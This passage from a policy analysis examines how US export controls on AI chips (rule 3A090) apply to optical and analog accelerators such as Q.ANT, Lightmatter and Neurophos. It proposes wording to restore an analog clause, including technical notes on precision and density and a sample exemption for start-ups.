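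The companies themselves give earlier delivery dates. Q.ANT plans to sell its combined systems in the second half of 2027, and Neurophos promised evaluation hardware for 2026 and commercial systems after that. If BIS started drafting a rule when the evaluation hardware reached customers and took a year, it would probably finish before large deliveries began. If it waited for evidence of large sales, as it did with the A800, the rule would probably miss the first several months of shipments.

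Those months could matter because relatively few fast chips can supply a lot of computing power. About 9,200 packages as fast as an Nvidia Rubin would match the combined TPP of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. At about 60 large dies per wafer, making them would take roughly 150 wafers if every die works, or 600 if a quarter do. A commercial foundry can process that many in days once the design is ready. Most of the warning time therefore comes before production starts, while the company is still getting its prototype to work.

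There is some evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, mostly in individual steps. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of its TPUs in hours instead of weeks or months, although other researchers dispute how much it improves on ordinary design tools. AI models that write software well should also help engineers write and check circuit descriptions. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. If a chip takes two years to design and another year to make, test and correct, halving the design time shortens the project from three years to two, and even instant design would still leave the year of making, testing and correcting the chip.

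### Components that bring an optical or analog system under control

The current rules can stop or delay an optical or analog machine that depends on a component they cover. The table shows which components the main designs need.

| Design | HBM | Digital chip at 16 nm or below | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurophos, planned | Almost certainly, for large models | Not disclosed | Yes, optics on top of an electronic chip |
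| Lightmatter | No | Yes, 12 nm | Yes, six chips in one package |
| EnCharge EN100 | No | Probably, 16 nm | Probably not |
| Lightelligence PACE | No | No, 28 nm | Probably, optics bonded to a control chip |
| Q.ANT card | No | Not for the optical chip | No |
| Mythic, first generation | No | No | No |
| Peking University solver | No | No, 40 nm | No |

The foundry presumption most affects Lightmatter's processor, which has 50 billion transistors. It affects the EN100 much less, because a 270-square-millimetre die at 16 nanometres holds only about 8 billion transistors. A foundry could easily show that the chip was below the 30 billion limit, unless the designer came from one of the countries no longer allowed to rebut the presumption this way.

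TSMC's own restrictions could affect a design like PACE, whose control chip is made on a process too old for the presumption to cover. TSMC could still make the control chip for a Chinese customer but might refuse to bond the optics to it. The customer could have a Chinese packaging company do the bonding instead.

The last three designs in the table need none of these components for their optical or analog parts. They are also slow, with a TPP between 0.1 and 200. The easiest way to get a fast chip that component controls don't cover would be the kind of large flash chip described earlier, made on an older process, but a large model would need thousands of them.

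Stacking the memory cells in many layers, as IBM proposes, would solve that problem but make the design depend on flash-manufacturing equipment. Since 2022 the United States has restricted equipment bound for Chinese factories that make flash memory with 128 or more layers. Chinese companies already make such memory, so the restrictions would slow a stacked analog design in China but not prevent it.

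### What slows an extension

Agreement with allies takes longer than drafting a US rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new control. In September 2024 the United States avoided this problem by coordinating new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment with a smaller group of partners. Exporters can ship these goods from the United States without a licence to countries that have adopted matching controls. The United States could coordinate a clause for analog chips in the same way, although each partner would have to change its own law.

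The European Commission can update the EU's list unless the European Parliament or the member states object within two months. For the 2025 update, this stage took about ten weeks, from September to November. But the Commission can only add items that reflect commitments made in international export control groups, and reaching those commitments takes much longer. The EU's entry for AI chips took effect about two years after the American text it follows. The EU would now have to amend the phrase "digital processing units" as well, or exporters such as Q.ANT would work under a different definition from their American competitors. A member state could act sooner by adding analog chips to its national list.

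US policy also changes direction often. Industry and partner governments protested against the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this left doubt about older BIS guidance that the rule had written into law. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips, wherever the companies are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that such companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, although officials dispute that this gap existed.

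BIS has also loosened some controls. Nine months after the H20 letter, it began case-by-case review of licences for China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, falls within these limits. The Affiliates Rule extends US blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

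A scandal can speed up rulemaking. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November 2026 rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's government, which objects to new controls, threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A small clause about analog chips would probably cause little protest from either side, but there is no scandal to make it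 a priority.

An analog clause also needs a fair way to score precision. Treating every machine as 8-bit, as BIS did in 2022, is simple but overrates a machine with five effective bits. Using the maker's stated bit length would let a company halve its score by calling an 8-bit machine 4-bit. Measuring effective bits would be fairest, but the result varies with temperature and array size, and better calibration software could raise it after export.

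BIS's January 2026 rule requires companies seeking case-by-case review to have an independent US laboratory test a sample from each shipment to confirm its TPP and memory bandwidth. A laboratory could also check how accurately an analog machine runs a set of standard models.

No clause would do much to restrict chips that Chinese companies make for use in China, as the Lightelligence case showed. In 2025 BIS wrote that exceeding its thresholds is "extremely challenging" without US technology, but that argument is weaker for optical parts than for digital chips.

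### Restoring the analog clause

BIS could restore coverage by changing the opening words of 3A090 and adding a few technical notes. It should not bring back the link condition of 2022 or the old way of counting operations. The entry could begin:

"Integrated circuits having one or more processing units, whether digital, analog, optical or mixed, where the integrated circuit has either of the following"

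The existing thresholds would follow. Four notes would settle most of the difficult cases:

- A processing unit is any circuit that multiplies and adds data. Converters, and links or switches that only move data, are not processing units.
- The bit length of an analog unit is 8, unless an approved laboratory has measured a different precision at the output.
- Each weight counts as one multiply-accumulate per new input. Weights that the user cannot change do not count.
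- If no die in the package has non-planar transistors, density is TPP divided by the total area of the processing dies.

The third note would exclude Q.ANT's Fourier component and chips whose structures are mostly fixed, such as LightGen. The last would give a density to large flash chips, which currently have none. BIS would not need a new law to make these changes, and the other duties tied to 3A090 would automatically apply to the added chips.

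The new clause would require a licence for hardly any optical or analog products at their current speeds. It would mainly affect planned machines such as the Neurophos processor.

BIS would not have to estimate the cost to small firms, because the law that requires such estimates does not apply to rules exempt from notice and comment. A company well below the threshold should have to do little more than one calculation from its datasheet. Uncertainty about the rule could add to that burden. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that small and medium-sized companies would "over-comply" and turn down legitimate exports because they could not follow the text. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing worked examples for a photonic mesh and a memory array.

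A company above the threshold would have to spend much more time and money. BIS estimates that a licence application takes about 30 minutes to fill in, but that excludes legal advice, laboratory tests and the wait for a decision. A start-up with five potential customers abroad could take months longer to ship its first evaluation units, whereas Nvidia can spread the same work over thousands of chips.

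BIS could let small companies send a few samples abroad after notifying it, without waiting for a licence. A limit of ten samples per customer and 50 per company would be more prudent than one in the hundreds, because 86 packages as fast as a Rubin are enough to exceed the threshold of the data-centre control.
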